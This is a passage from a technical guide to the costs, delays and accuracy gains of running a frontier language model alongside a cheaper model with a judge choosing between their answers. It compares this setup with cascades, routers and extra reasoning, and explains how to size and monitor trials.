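This version doesn't always save money. Two mathematics answers at Flash's price cost 10.2 cents, almost as much as one answer from Opus. The 8-cent adjudication brings the total to 18.2 cents, or an average of 12.2 cents if only a quarter of tasks need it.

Command-line tasks leave much more money for adjudication. Two Flash runs cost 61 cents, so adjudication could cost up to $1.32 before the total reached the price of an Opus run. But Flash completed only 3 of the 30 tasks, while Opus completed 13, and a judge has no successful run to select when both Flash runs fail. The software also has no frontier answer to return if adjudication fails.

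### Current prices and a second pair

Yang and colleagues priced Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, which matches Anthropic's *Pricing*. For Flash, they used the peak price. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives off-peak prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and DeepSeek (2026) confirms that off-peak prices are half the peak prices.

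DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. These make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week and correspond to the working day in China. Outside peak hours, Flash's mathematics answer costs about 2.6 cents, and the total falls from 17.4 cents to just under 15 cents.

The price gap is even wider between Anthropic's own models. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output, while Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth as much. The table applies these prices to the mathematics example, assuming Fable writes as much as Opus did and Haiku as much as Flash did.

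| | Opus 5.5 and V4.1 Flash (peak price) | Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier answer | 10.3 cents | 20.6 cents |
| Cheaper answer | 5.1 cents | 2.1 cents |
| One adjudication | 8.0 cents | 16.0 cents |
| Total, all tasks adjudicated | 23.4 cents | 38.7 cents |
| Total, a quarter adjudicated | 17.4 cents | 26.7 cents |
| Extra over the frontier model alone, a quarter adjudicated | 7.1 cents | 6.1 cents |

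With a quarter of tasks adjudicated, the second model adds slightly less to the bill in the Fable pair than in the Opus pair, although Fable costs twice as much as Opus. About two thirds of the extra cost in the Fable pair comes from adjudication. Once the partner is this cheap, an even cheaper one saves very little, so it makes more sense to look for a more accurate one.

Haiku's low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, Anthropic charges five times as much for both input and output.

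### The price of an avoided error

The cost of each avoided error is the extra cost per task divided by the lift. When Opus adjudicates a quarter of tasks, the Opus and Flash pair costs 7.1 cents more per task than Opus alone. If the lift is 1 percentage point, each avoided error costs 7.1 cents ÷ 0.01, or about $7.

Over 1,000 tasks, the developer pays $71 more and gets a net ten fewer wrong answers. In the 90/80 example, the judge with a 60% rescue rate and a 10% damage rate corrects 24 answers and spoils 14. If the spoiled answers are on more important tasks than the corrected ones, the arrangement could do harm even with a positive lift.

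The price depends heavily on the lift, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

| Lift | Price per avoided error, a quarter adjudicated | Price per avoided error, all adjudicated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $3.55 | $6.55 |
| 1 point | $7.10 | $13.10 |
| 0.5 points | $14.20 | $26.20 |
| 0.3 points | $23.67 | $43.67 |
| 0 or less | no errors avoided | no errors avoided |

The arrangement is worth its cost only if a typical error costs more than the figure in the table. At $7.10, it almost breaks even on errors that take an employee paid $42 an hour ten minutes to fix, since each one costs $7. A wrong answer in a trivia app costs far less, and a wrong figure in a signed contract could cost far more.

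Running Opus and Flash together probably wouldn't raise accuracy by 1 point over Opus alone on these mathematics problems. Opus solved 57 of the 60 and Flash solved 46, so the accuracy gap is 18.3 points and the headroom is at most 5. The judge's rescue rate would have to be at least 4.7 times its damage rate to break even, but the earlier estimate for a stronger model judging two answers was about 3 times. The $7 figure illustrates the calculation, but a developer who ran this pair would probably pay more for slightly worse answers.

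*How to Evaluate an LLM Model Ensemble Before Production* suggests using total cost divided by the number of acceptable answers instead. That 2026 guide is for users of AISIX, a program that sends one request to several models and then to a judge. The measure is useful for setting a budget but poor for deciding whether to add a second model. Cost per acceptable answer falls only if accuracy rises by a larger percentage than cost. In the example, cost rises by 69%, which no improvement on a 90% accurate model could match. The measure also counts only the fees for producing a wrong answer, but the reason to pay for a second model is that errors cost more than those fees.

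The guide sensibly recommends pricing every attempt, including retries, at the rate for the model that ran it, and recording an unknown price as missing rather than zero.

### Working out the delay

The two models answer at the same time, so only the slower one affects the wait.

delay = slower of the two answers + adjudication, if it runs

Suppose the frontier model takes 40 seconds, the cheaper model takes 15 and adjudication takes 20. If the two models run in parallel, the user waits 60 seconds, compared with 40 for the frontier model alone. Running all three calls one after another would take 75 seconds. The software has to allow both models to run at once. vLLM has a setting that limits the number of simultaneous calls, and setting it to one would make the calls run one after another.

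If a gate skips adjudication on three quarters of tasks, users wait 40 seconds for those tasks and 60 seconds for the rest. The average wait is 45 seconds, which matches neither case. Test results should therefore include the median and the 95th percentile (the wait that only 5% of requests exceed) as well as the average.

The cheaper model can take longer to answer. Flash seems to have written about eight times as much as Opus on the mathematics problems. If both wrote at the same speed and Opus took 40 seconds, Flash would need about five and a half minutes. OpenRouter offers a faster version of its merging service that uses models with similar speeds, to avoid long waits for one slow model.

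In the code review test by Xiang and colleagues, a review by Claude Opus 4.7 added 50 seconds when Opus had written the program and 73 seconds when GPT-5.5 had. If choosing between two programs took about as long, the parallel arrangement would take roughly 136 to 159 seconds, compared with 86 for Opus alone.

A developer can shorten the wait by paying for Anthropic's fast mode, which generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at double the price. Using it only for adjudication could cut that step from 20 seconds to about 8. In the Opus example, this adds 8 cents to each adjudicated task, or an average of 2 cents across all tasks.

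### Slow calls and time limits

Each extra call makes it more likely that a slow one will delay the task. Suppose that 2% of calls to any model take more than two minutes, so a frontier model alone is this slow on 2% of tasks. With two models answering, at least one is this slow on about 4% of tasks, and adding a judge call to every task raises that to about 6%. With eight models, the most that OpenRouter's service allows, at least one answer is this slow on about 15% of tasks, before counting the judge call. These figures assume that slow calls are independent, but if the models run on the same provider's servers, a busy period may slow them all.

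A time limit stops a stalled call from holding up the rest, but it may not cap the whole request. In AISIX, the limit applies separately to each candidate call and to the judge, so a limit of 10 seconds allows a total wait of about 20 seconds, and retries can add more. A customer can also set a minimum number of answers. A low minimum makes the service more tolerant of failures, but it doesn't shorten the wait, because the software starts the judge only after every model has finished or timed out.

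A better rule for one frontier model and one cheaper model is to start a five-second countdown when the frontier model finishes. If the cheaper model hasn't answered before the countdown ends, the software cancels its call and returns the frontier answer. In the 40-second example, waiting for the cheaper model then adds at most five seconds. The provider may still charge for tokens the model wrote before the call was cancelled, so the cost log should include them.

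If the countdown ends before the cheaper model answers, any correction that answer would have brought is lost. If this happens on 4% of tasks, the loss is about 4% of the lift, or more if the late tasks are the difficult ones, where a second answer would have helped most. The log should record how often the cheaper model is late.

A slow frontier call needs a different remedy, because its answer is the one the user would otherwise receive. The software can send a second copy of the request once the first has taken longer than 95% of calls normally do, and use whichever answer arrives first. This adds about 5% to the number of frontier calls, or half a cent per task in the Opus example, and it mostly helps when the delay comes from a busy server. If the problem needs long reasoning, the second copy will probably be slow too.

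AISIX also returns an error if the judge fails, even when both candidates are ready. A developer who wants to fall back on the frontier answer has to build that separately.

### Why a streamed answer has to wait

Chatbots usually *stream* an answer, showing the words as the model writes them. A frontier model that takes 40 seconds might spend 25 of them on hidden reasoning, so the user starts reading after 25 seconds. With adjudication, the system can't show an answer until the frontier model has chosen one, at 60 seconds. This adds 35 seconds to the wait for the first word, but only 20 seconds to the total time.

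Streaming is still impossible with an agreement gate, because the software can't compare the two answers until both are finished. AISIX can stream the judge's text only after all the candidates have finished. When the judge only picks a candidate, the chosen text is already complete and can appear all at once.

The software could instead stream the frontier model's answer as a draft and replace it if the judge prefers the cheaper model's. Most users would then notice no extra delay, but someone might copy or act on the draft before the replacement arrives. This approach therefore suits a document that a person will edit for an hour better than an answer about a medicine dose.

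### Cutting the bill

With selection, an agreement gate is usually the best first step. In the Opus example, it saves 6 cents per task without changing any answer the judge could have improved, but it saves little when the outputs rarely match. A gate based on test scores can also save little. In the programming test by Yang and colleagues, the best programs tied in 465 of the 498 sets of candidates, so a judge called only to break ties would still have run almost every time. For essays and reports, there may be no useful way to tell whether two answers match, in which case every task needs the judge.

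After the gate, the 17.4 cents consists of 10.3 for the Opus answer, 5.1 for the Flash answer and 2.0 for adjudication. Running Flash off-peak saves 2.6 cents, more than removing the judge would. Limiting how long Flash can reason also saves money, but it may lower Flash's accuracy and widen the gap the judge has to overcome.

A shorter verdict costs less. In the 8-cent adjudication, 6.8 cents pays for the 3,400 tokens Opus writes. Cutting those to 1,000 lowers the cost of the call to 3.2 cents. Leaving out the written explanation is fairly safe, though it makes wrong choices harder to investigate. Cutting the hidden reasoning is riskier because, in the test of research proposals described earlier, Claude Fable 5 needed that reasoning to agree with experts more often.

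Sending the judge only the finished answers, not the reasoning, can save much more. If a provider made Flash's full 42,000 tokens of mathematical working available, reading them with Opus would cost about 17 cents, more than three times the cost of generating them with Flash. Reading a 1,000-token worked solution would cost 0.4 cents. The judge might miss an error that appears only in the longer working, so it's worth asking the cheaper model for a short solution with the key steps, not just the final number.

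*Prompt caching* lets a provider store text that a model has already read and charge less when the same model reads it again. It seems ideal for the judge, which needs the same question and documents that the frontier model has just read. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes, then 5% of the normal price to read it again.

Reading a 50,000-token contract normally costs 20 cents, storing it in the cache costs 25 cents, and reading the stored copy costs 1 cent. If every task goes to adjudication, caching lowers the reading cost per task from 40 cents to 26. If a gate sends only some tasks to adjudication, the developer still pays the extra 5 cents for storage on every task but recovers it only on the adjudicated ones. Caching then saves money only if more than about 26% of tasks are adjudicated, and at 25% it adds a fraction of a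 cent to the average cost per task.

Caching is more likely to save money when many tasks share the same long text, such as a company manual. The shared text usually has to come first in both prompts, with the judge's instructions after it. If the frontier model takes more than five minutes to answer, the stored copy may expire before the judge reads it. Storing the text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, so reusing it only once doesn't save money.

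Providers give larger discounts on work that can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that customers submit in batches. For several current models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. The judge can't start until the candidates are ready, so using an eight-hour window for each stage could mean a 16-hour wait.

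In the example, batch prices for Opus and off-peak prices for Flash reduce the total from 17.4 cents to 8.7 cents per task. The batch discount would also reduce the cost of using Opus alone, from 10.3 cents to 5.2 cents. With these discounts, the parallel setup costs about 3.5 cents more per task than Opus alone, which lowers the cost of each avoided error to about $3.50 at a 1-point lift.

Finally, a developer can use the arrangement only for tasks where a mistake is expensive. If those are 10% of all tasks, the average bill rises by about 7% instead of 69%. The price per avoided error stays the same if the lift is unchanged, but each avoided error is worth more. The developer has to measure the lift on these tasks separately, because they may be harder than average and the judge may do worse on them.

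The rule for choosing these tasks can also miss some. A rule based on stakes, such as every refund above $500, is simple to write and check, but a rule based on difficulty has to predict where the frontier model will fail. By default, OpenRouter's service lets the model that receives the request decide, and that model can answer directly if it judges the task simple enough. It may then skip the second opinion when it is confident but wrong, so OpenRouter also offers a setting that makes the model get one every time.

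## Testing the arrangement against other uses of the same money

In the previous section's mathematics example, adding DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and occasional adjudication to Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 7 cents per task. A developer could instead spend that money on longer reasoning or put it towards a second Opus answer. Even if the combination beats Opus alone, that doesn't show that adding the cheaper model is the best use of the money. To test that fairly, the developer would need to run the main alternatives on the same tasks.

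| Alternative | Where it does best |
|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | Tasks it already gets nearly all right |
| Frontier model with more reasoning | Hard tasks, if the current setting is low |
| Two frontier answers, same adjudication | Tasks where the model's answers vary between attempts |
| Cheaper model sampled several times | Tasks it often solves, with tests to pick the right attempt |
| Cascade | Saving money when easy answers are recognisable |
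| Router | Saving money when the type of request shows which model will do |

### More reasoning or a better single model

Raising the reasoning setting is the easiest alternative to try. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, Opus 5.5 scored 17.0 points higher at medium effort than at low. High effort added another 5.9 points, and extra-high effort added 4.0 more. Even the last gain is much larger than the 1-point lift in the 90/80 example.

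A higher effort setting doesn't always improve results. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on ten tasks in AI algorithm design, and no level was best on every task. On one task, it scored 1.00 at the three lowest levels and below 0.25 at the two highest. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Opus 5 passed 34 of 45 hard tasks with an old version of Claude Code that leaves extended thinking off. This was within one task of its results with the normal version and cost 44% as much.

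A different frontier model may also be better and cheaper. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 succeeded 81% and 77% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Fable 5.1, which cost more than twice as much. It makes sense to compare the available frontier models on their own before pairing one with a cheaper model.

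For large coding jobs, the money could instead go to parallel subagents that run the same model. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 90.7 without subagents and 95.5 with them, at 3.1 times the cost. That result comes from ten tasks with one run each.

### A second answer from the frontier model

Comparing the arrangement with two runs of the frontier model shows whether a gain comes from the cheaper model or only from the second attempt. On the DRACO research tasks, merging Opus with itself produced most of the improvement.

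A second attempt helps only if it differs from the first. *Rosetta* (2026), a system that builds performance models from research papers, runs its whole process three times and has a selector pick the best run. The runs differed in their basic approach, and the first, second and third won about equally often. Repeated attempts seem to differ much less when the task is marking student work. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found agreement of 0.886 to 0.969 between repeated calls to one model, where 1 is perfect agreement, which left almost nothing for voting to correct.

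The frontier model may also be a poor judge of its own attempts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers per question from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing one. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the answer chosen by the model's own scoring was right 30.0% of the time, its most common answer 36.7%, and the answer that other models agreed with 56.7%. On graduate science questions, choosing by other models' agreement beat the most common answer by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. A cheaper model might therefore help break a tie between two frontier answers, even if it rarely supplies the only correct one.

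Two Opus answers cost 20.6 cents before adjudication, while the whole Opus and Flash arrangement costs 17.4 cents. The second Opus answer therefore has to produce a larger lift to be equally good value.

Some of the money could instead pay for training the cheaper model on the developer's own kind of task. In the forecasting tests of *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Mixing in a fine-tuned version of the open model gpt-oss-120b gained about 2.7 points. These mixes were weighted averages of probabilities, so a judge that picks one answer may gain less.

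### Several answers from the cheaper model

Yang and colleagues compared their low-cost models with one attempt by Opus 5.5, counting the cost of every call, including the judge's. The table gives the results for Flash, the strongest of the low-cost models. The setup in the last column is three answers and a judge for mathematics and programming, and a choice among four plans for the agent tasks.

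| Task | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash with extra candidates and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57 solved, 10.3 cents | 46 solved, 5.1 cents | 52 solved, 17.6 cents |
| Programming (100) | 93 solved, 2.8 cents | 99 solved, 1.3 cents | 96 solved, 7.7 cents |
| App workflows (160) | 148 solved, 9.7 cents | 78 solved, 2.0 cents | 81 solved, 2.6 cents |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 13 solved, $1.93 | 3 solved, 30.7 cents | 3 solved, 43.8 cents |

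In mathematics, Flash with a judge cost 71% more than Opus and solved five fewer problems. A three-way vote solved 50 problems for 14.4 cents. At Flash's off-peak price, the judged version costs 8.8 cents and the vote costs 7.2 cents. Both are then cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

In programming, Flash alone was the best and cheapest choice. Opus also reaches 99 once the missing numpy library is available, but Flash still costs less than half as much. A second model could then add at most one point to Opus's score, so there is little reason to run both.

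Larger groups of models can waste even more money. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best possible group of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost, but it could be identified only by knowing the test results. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the best two-stage combination got 186 of 300 claims right, the same number as the 9-billion-parameter model alone.

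### Cascades

*LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade in front of Opus 5.5. The system turns questions such as "how many orders shipped last month" into database queries. A 7-billion-parameter model running locally tries up to 32 queries and scores the results. If the best result scores well ahead of the next, the system returns it. Otherwise, it sends the question and the leading candidates to Opus, which can query the database itself.

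The small model answered about half of the questions without Opus. Savings in the table are relative to Opus alone.

| Test | Opus alone | Opus shown the small model's candidates | Cascade | Saving from the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 BIRD questions, three runs | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 30.1% |
| 693 questions from two other public sets | 88.3% | 86.9% | 88.2% | 19.9% |
| 227 questions on new databases | 97.4% | – | 94.3% | 20.1% |

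None of the differences between the cascade and Opus alone was statistically significant, but the 3.1-point drop on the new databases would matter if it is real.

Showing Opus the candidates on every question, which resembles review, raised accuracy by 1.3 points on one set and lowered it by 1.4 on another. On the second set, it also cost about 23% more than Opus alone, judging by the reported savings. The cascade looks like the better use of this small model.

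*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, from October 2026, proposes a way to decide which answers to pass up without labelled data. It scores each answer from the weak model as follows:

score = chance that the strong model would disagree with this answer − chance that two strong answers would disagree with each other

The subtraction avoids wasting calls on questions where the strong model's answer is also uncertain. During training, both models answer a set of prompts several times. Small predictors then learn to estimate the two chances from the weak model's internal activity, which the developer must therefore be able to read. In use, the system calls the strong model only if the score is high enough.

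The table shows accuracy when the system passed 20% of tasks to the strong model.

| Task | Weak model alone | Full score | First term only | Predictor trained on correct answers | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.0% | 51.3% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 57.8% |
| Database queries | 49.9% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 69.8% |
| Programming | 44.7% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 50.1% | 64.6% |

The full score clearly helped in mathematics but made almost no difference elsewhere. It beat the predictor trained on correct answers because that predictor finds questions the weak model gets wrong, including many the strong model also gets wrong. The models were small, and the strong one in mathematics was GPT-4o-mini. The test shows how to ration calls to a stronger model, not how to outperform it.

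### Routers

Routing is harder because the router chooses a model before seeing any answer. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by an average of only 0.22 points, and even the best setups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below what perfect choices would have scored. A simple method that looks up similar past questions did about as well as the elaborate ones. Using ten times as much training data, together with larger and fully trained text encoders, added only 1.24 points on average.

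The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall. They picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on questions that few models could answer, where the choice matters most. Lu and colleagues suggest letting routers see partial answers. Adjudication goes further by showing the judge complete answers.

Routers can still beat the best single model by a little. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages from a benchmark with 33 models, where the best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect choice 91.6%. Selectors can also fall short outside language models. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) used five statistical models to predict which students would drop out of a course. A perfect choice among them would have gained 9.7 points, but none of the trained selectors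 beat the best model.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much a system could gain by reading the models' answers instead of choosing a model in advance. A perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, and a perfect judge that sees one answer from each model would make 66% fewer. Real routers and judges reduce errors by much less.

Another approach is to have the cheaper model predict its own performance. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, asked 11 models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would rate their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than guessing. Their predictions improved when they were given a report card listing the rating they most often received on each of five datasets. Fine-tuning raised prediction accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points for a Llama model with 1 billion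 parameters, but by only 7 points for one with 8 billion.

Those gains may overstate how useful the predictions are for routing. If a model's answers on a dataset are usually rated "bad", it can predict the ratings well by always predicting "bad", without distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Ashley and colleagues didn't test a complete routing system, so the study has no accuracy or cost figures to compare with those of the frontier model alone.

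### Setting up the trial

The developer should choose the cheaper model, prompts and thresholds on one set of tasks, then test the finished setup on another. Yang and colleagues fixed their 350 test tasks in advance and excluded any that a model had seen during development. Memon and colleagues also set their targets in advance. Otherwise, they could easily have called their first run a success, even though it saved 29.9% against a target of 30% and missed two other targets.

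The test tasks should be private or recent, so that the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Opus 5.5 reproduced 48% to 92% of the reference queries in the public database sets word for word, without seeing how the databases were organised. Its accuracy as an agent held up on renamed and new databases, so memorisation may not have contributed much to it.

For each task, the software can save two answers from the frontier model, one from the cheaper model, and the judge's verdict when the first frontier answer is paired with each of the other two. The first frontier answer is also the baseline, so a lucky or unlucky one affects every arrangement equally. The developer can also try a new decision rule on the saved answers without generating them again.

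Every call counts towards the cost, including retries and judging. A result that is still missing or unreadable after any fallback has run counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues scored the 15 runs without a final record this way in their test.

When a developer tests several alternatives, one may look good by luck, so the developer should name the main comparison beforehand. For example, Flash's improvement from 46 to 52 mathematics problems solved had a p-value of 0.031 by itself, but it was no longer significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for the 44 comparisons they made.

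Repeated runs matter too. Memon and colleagues' cascade saved 24.8%, 32.9% and 32.5% in three runs on the same questions.

### How many tasks the trial needs

When two arrangements answer the same tasks, only the tasks that one gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. McNemar's test checks whether those tasks are split too unevenly to be luck. Of the 45 coding tasks in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5.3-codex solved six that Claude Opus 4.6 missed, and Opus solved none that GPT missed. If the models were equally good, all six would go to the same model about 3% of the time.

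If the judge rescues a share r of all tasks and damages a share s, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (r + s) / (r − s)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so four out of five such trials would detect a real difference of this size. In the 90/80 example, the judge with a 60% rescue rate and a 10% damage rate rescues 2.4% of tasks and damages 1.4%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.038 / 0.0001, or about 3,000 tasks.

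| Damage rate | Tasks rescued | Tasks damaged | Lift | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.7 points | 840 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.0 point | 3,000 |
| 12% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.7 points | 6,200 |
| 15% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.3 points | 39,000 |

With 300 tasks, the 10% judge would typically rescue seven tasks and damage four. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time.

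At the Opus and Flash mathematics prices, two frontier answers, one cheaper answer and adjudication of a quarter of each pairing cost about 30 cents per task, or $900 for 3,000 tasks. Marking the answers may cost more, but if the judge only selects between answers, not every task needs marking. The arrangement's result can differ from the frontier model's only where the judge picks the cheaper model's answer. In the example, that is about 160 of the 3,000 tasks, so marking both answers on those is enough to measure the lift over the frontier model alone. Marking all 630 or so disagreements also gives the headroom, the damage pool and the judge's two rates. If the judge merges answers instead, every task needs marking, because merging can spoil an answer that both models got right.

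The formula assumes the tasks are independent. Many tasks in *Argo-Bench* are variants of a shared scenario, so the paper calculates its margins of error by resampling the 146 scenarios. Similarly, a developer learns much less from 3,000 requests made from 300 templates than from 3,000 unrelated ones.

### What a smaller trial can settle

A trial too small to confirm that a setup works can still show that it doesn't. In the 90/80 example, 500 tasks contain about 20 in the headroom and 70 in the damage pool. If the judge picks the wrong answer on 28 of those 70, its damage rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 52%. Even if it picked the right answer on every headroom task, it would need a damage rate below 29% to break even, so the developer can reject the setup without a larger trial.

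If the judge loses only seven, the interval runs from 5% to 19%. That is promising, but 12 rescues out of 20 could still mean a true rescue rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. The same 500 tasks can also show that the headroom is close to zero, in which case no judge is worth testing.

### Monitoring and repeating the test

Once the arrangement is in use, the software should log how often the two models agree and how often the frontier model chooses the cheaper model's answer. A sudden change in either rate may mean the requests have changed, a provider has updated a model, or something has broken.

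Neither rate shows whether the judge is right. For that, a person needs to check a random sample of *overrides*, the tasks where the judge picked the cheaper model's answer, without knowing which model wrote which. With selection,

lift = override rate × (share of overrides that fix an error − share that cause one)

Suppose the judge overrides the frontier model on 5.3% of tasks. In a sample of 100 overrides, the reviewer finds that 45 fixed an error, 26 caused one and 29 replaced one wrong answer with another. That is a net gain of 19 correct answers per 100 overrides, so the estimated gain in accuracy across all tasks is 5.3% × 0.19, or 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.9. Checking a few tasks where the judge kept the frontier model's answer will show where it should have chosen the cheaper model's.

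A new model release is a good reason to repeat the whole test. In *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol beat its predecessor by 12.8 points. An upgrade can also make an existing pair less accurate than the frontier model alone. If the frontier model in the example improves from 90% to 95% and the cheaper model stays at 80%, the accuracy gap grows to 15 points. The headroom falls to 2%, assuming it is still half of what independent errors would give. With the same rescue and damage rates, the pair's 1.0-point gain over the frontier model becomes a 0.5-point loss.

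Changes to prompts, tools or prices can also change which alternative is best. A developer who saves the old tasks and answers only has to run what changed and any judging that depends on it, but should still add some new tasks each time.

### Using disagreement as a warning

A second model can be useful even if no judge can choose reliably between the answers, because the system can send a task to a person when the models disagree. In the 90/80 example, the models disagree on about 21% of tasks by the earlier estimate. The frontier model is wrong on a third of those tasks, but on only about 4% of the tasks where the models agree. A person who checked every disagreement and always found the right answer would raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. Checking the same number of tasks at random would raise it to about 92%. This use needs no adjudication call, but the person's time will probably cost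 far more than the call would.

The evidence on real models is encouraging but indirect. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* sampled models many times to estimate how often they disagreed. Sending the strong model the tasks with the most disagreement improved accuracy more than sending it the tasks the weak model was most likely to get wrong, as long as it received no more than 40% of the tasks. This shows that disagreement can reveal a weak model's correctable mistakes, but a warning system has to find the frontier model's mistakes, which are rarer.

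Disagreement over an agent's individual steps can be a poor guide to which steps should go to a stronger model. In an online shopping test, the routing system passed about 20% of steps to a stronger model. It completed 6.5% of tasks when it chose those steps by disagreement alone, 16.0% when it chose them at random, and 21.0% when it used the full score. Two different clicks can both be reasonable, so comparing the agents' final outputs is probably better.

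A warning system shouldn't use the full score unchanged, either. The score lowers a task's priority when the frontier model gives different answers on two attempts, because another call to that model is unlikely to help. But a person might help a great deal, so in a warning system those differing answers are a reason to ask someone to check.

A warning based on disagreement between models misses the errors they share. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made the most similar errors of any two different models in their study, even though different companies built them. If reviewers can check only 5% of tasks, the developer should compare possible warnings by how many of the frontier model's errors each one finds within that 5%.
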